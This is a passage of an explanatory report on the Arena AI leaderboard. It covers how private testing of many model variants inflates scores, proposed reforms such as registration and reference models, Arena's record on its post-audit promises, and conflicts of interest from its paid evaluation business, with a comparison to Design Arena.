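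By then, leading medical journals had begun to require registration. They would publish the results of a trial starting from July 2005 only if the researchers had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry states what the trial will measure and how many patients it will include. A 2007 US law also required the results of many trials to be reported, usually within a year of completion. Compliance was poor at first, and Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they checked had reported on time.

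A leaderboard could enforce registration more easily. Arena knows about every test run on it and already gives each anonymous model its own label. It would only have to publish the number of variants the company had tested alongside each new score. Readers could then demand a larger lead from a company that had tested more variants. With 3,000 votes for each model, a lead has to be about 15 points to be convincing if the company tested one variant, and about 24 points if it tested 27.

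Registration also commits a company to a main ranking in advance, which matters more as leaderboards multiply. In November 2025 alone, Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields, including law and medicine. If a lead would occur by chance 5% of the time in each of eight independent rankings, a company that checks all eight has a 34% chance of finding at least one. A company that had named its main ranking beforehand could still announce the others, but readers would know that it had picked them afterwards.

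The comparison with medicine is imperfect because drug companies screen thousands of compounds in the laboratory without registering each one, and testing a chatbot draft that is later rejected may be more like that screening than like a trial on patients. But a drug company can't submit its screening results as proof that the chosen compound works. It has to run a separate trial on patients, just as the rule about fresh votes would require new votes on the chosen model.

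### Withdrawals, reference models and sampling rates

Singh and colleagues suggest removing the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each licence group to end the imbalance in withdrawals. Applying this rule once to the 243 models in the audit would remove about 36 proprietary, 25 open-weight and 12 fully open-source models and leave 170. The audit found only 38 still active. If the same total traffic were spread over 170 models instead of 38, each would collect new votes at less than a quarter of the rate, and the standard error from those votes would be about twice as large.

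Removing equal shares of open and proprietary models would keep open models' scores from going out of date more often than proprietary models' scores, but it would not update the scores of the models removed. If open models were weaker on average, the platform would also have to drop some proprietary models that voters prefer to the open ones it keeps. Removing models by score also introduces a small bias, because a model that falls below the cutoff by chance gets no further votes to correct its score.

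A different remedy is to keep a few old models in the matchups permanently, as reference models that link generations never compared directly. Suppose a model from 2024 and one from 2026 each get 400 votes against each of five reference models of similar strength. The standard error of the gap between the two is then about 11 points. If both win 90% of these votes because the reference models are weak, the standard error rises to about 18 points, so the platform would need to add stronger reference models from time to time.

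Reference models would also show when the test itself has changed. If the gap between two frozen models moves by 30 points from one year to the next, and each year's estimate rests on 3,000 direct votes, chance is an unlikely explanation, so users' tastes or prompts must have changed. Only open-weight models suit this role, because a company can switch off or alter a model it runs. The drawback is that voters would keep seeing answers from outdated models.

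An easier reform would be for Arena to publish the probability of each pairing. Outsiders could then recalculate the weights and check whether some companies' models appear more often. Rivals might use these rates to spot private tests, but Arena could avoid this by reporting all code-named models as one group. Singh and colleagues instead recommend the active sampling formula, which favours pairs with few votes regardless of who made the models. Arena could publish its rates under that formula or any other pairing rule.

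Arena has moved slightly the other way. In April 2026, it still gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of its adjustments. By October, it had removed the example and mentioned only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

### What Arena has changed since the audit

After the Llama 4 affair, LMArena promised to change its rules so that the confusion would not recur, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It made more promises in its reply to the audit, and in mid-2025 it added one about vote data to its policy. The table shows where these promises stood in autumn 2026.

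| Promise | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State that every developer may test several variants | The policy now includes this, without a cap | Kept |
| Mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes if more than ten variants were in testing | A "preliminary" label covers every model first tested anonymously, until it has "enough" fresh votes | Changed |
| Mark retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Kept |
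| Make clearer how models are retired | The policy gives examples of reasons but no thresholds | Unverifiable |
| Share all votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 | Arena releases "a fraction" of its data | Changed |
| Prevent another mix-up like Llama 4 | New rules cover models listed before release | Kept, but compliance is unverifiable |

Arena added the "preliminary" label to its policy on 18 September 2025 and kept it in both 2026 versions. The label is broader than the promise, since it applies even if a company tested only one variant. It is also vaguer, because the policy doesn't fix the number of votes after which Arena removes it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Arena removes the label at the right time. The label looks the same whether the company tested two variants or 27.

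Under the rules that followed Llama 4, a company that wants a public score before its model is generally available must announce a release within two weeks, confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the models turn out to differ. The rules don't require written confirmation when a company tests a model under a code name and then releases it in the usual way. They also don't specify how Arena would detect a difference.

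Arena has become more careful about how it names models. It lists the same image model separately when different companies host it, and it has added dates to the names of older versions so that readers don't confuse them with newer ones.

The change in data sharing matters most to auditors. After leaving LMSYS, LMArena stopped maintaining the old ranking code and later replaced it with Arena-Rank, which produces its current leaderboards. Anyone can run Arena-Rank, but the July 2025 dataset in its instructions has about 140,000 comparisons, less than 5% of the 3 million votes the platform had reported by that April. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they can't reproduce the current leaderboard or look for missing votes. The company still maintains that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data.

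Arena's *How It Works*, the introduction for ordinary users, mentions that the community helps test unreleased models and that developers receive some of the community's feedback. It gives no figures for variants per company or sampling rates. The only total Arena has given dates from April 2025, when it counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

### When the ranked companies pay

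Arena had no commercial product when the audit appeared. On 16 September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs, other businesses and developers assessments based on its users' votes. On 29 June 2026 it announced that sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use, so the figure is not contracted income for the year.

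In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

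The companies that compete on the public leaderboard are also Arena's customers. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes even the appearance of favouritism as a danger to the business, because customers pay for a ranking they believe money can't influence. This danger is also the best argument in Arena's defence, since Arena would lose the trust of voters and its other customers if it were caught favouring one. Nobody has shown that a payment changed a score, and the public votes without seeing the models' names. The income also pays for a service that users get free.

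The conflict is more serious when Arena sets its rules. According to Sacra, customers pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use. A company that tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each uses 81,000 votes, while one that tests three uses 9,000. If Arena charges for such tests, a strict cap on variants would reduce its sales. Arena doesn't mention prices in its public policy, so outsiders can't tell which private tests are free.

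Paying customers may also get human feedback that they can use to train their models, not just measure them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply such feedback. A lab that can afford more of it can adapt its models to the voters who will later rank them. The lab would then have an advantage that a university group could not match, even if every vote were genuine and every calculation correct.

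Arena could reduce the suspicion by publishing which ranked companies are customers and how many private votes each one used. Customers might object to revealing how much they test, but the disclosure would let outsiders check whether companies that spend more also rank higher.

### Design Arena's lower threshold

Design Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare AI-made websites, images and other designs, has a business similar to Arena's and also uses a Bradley-Terry fit, but it accepts less precise scores. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, a model needs around 200 comparisons for a reliable score, while Arena requires at least 1,000.

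| | Design Arena | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | About 200 | At least 1,000 |
| 95% interval at that number | ±48 points | ±22 points |
| Average error of the best of 27 identical variants | 49 points | 22 points |

The last two rows assume evenly matched opponents. They show what would happen if a company chose among private variants at each platform's minimum, and don't imply that any company has done this on Design Arena. A low threshold lets new models and small developers onto the list quickly, but it makes a rule about fresh votes more important.

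Design Arena earns most of its income by selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers, according to Sacra's *Design Arena private evaluation services*, so it has the same conflict of interest as Arena. Developers who dislike Arena's rules have few alternatives. Yupp, a start-up that also ranked models by public votes, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million.
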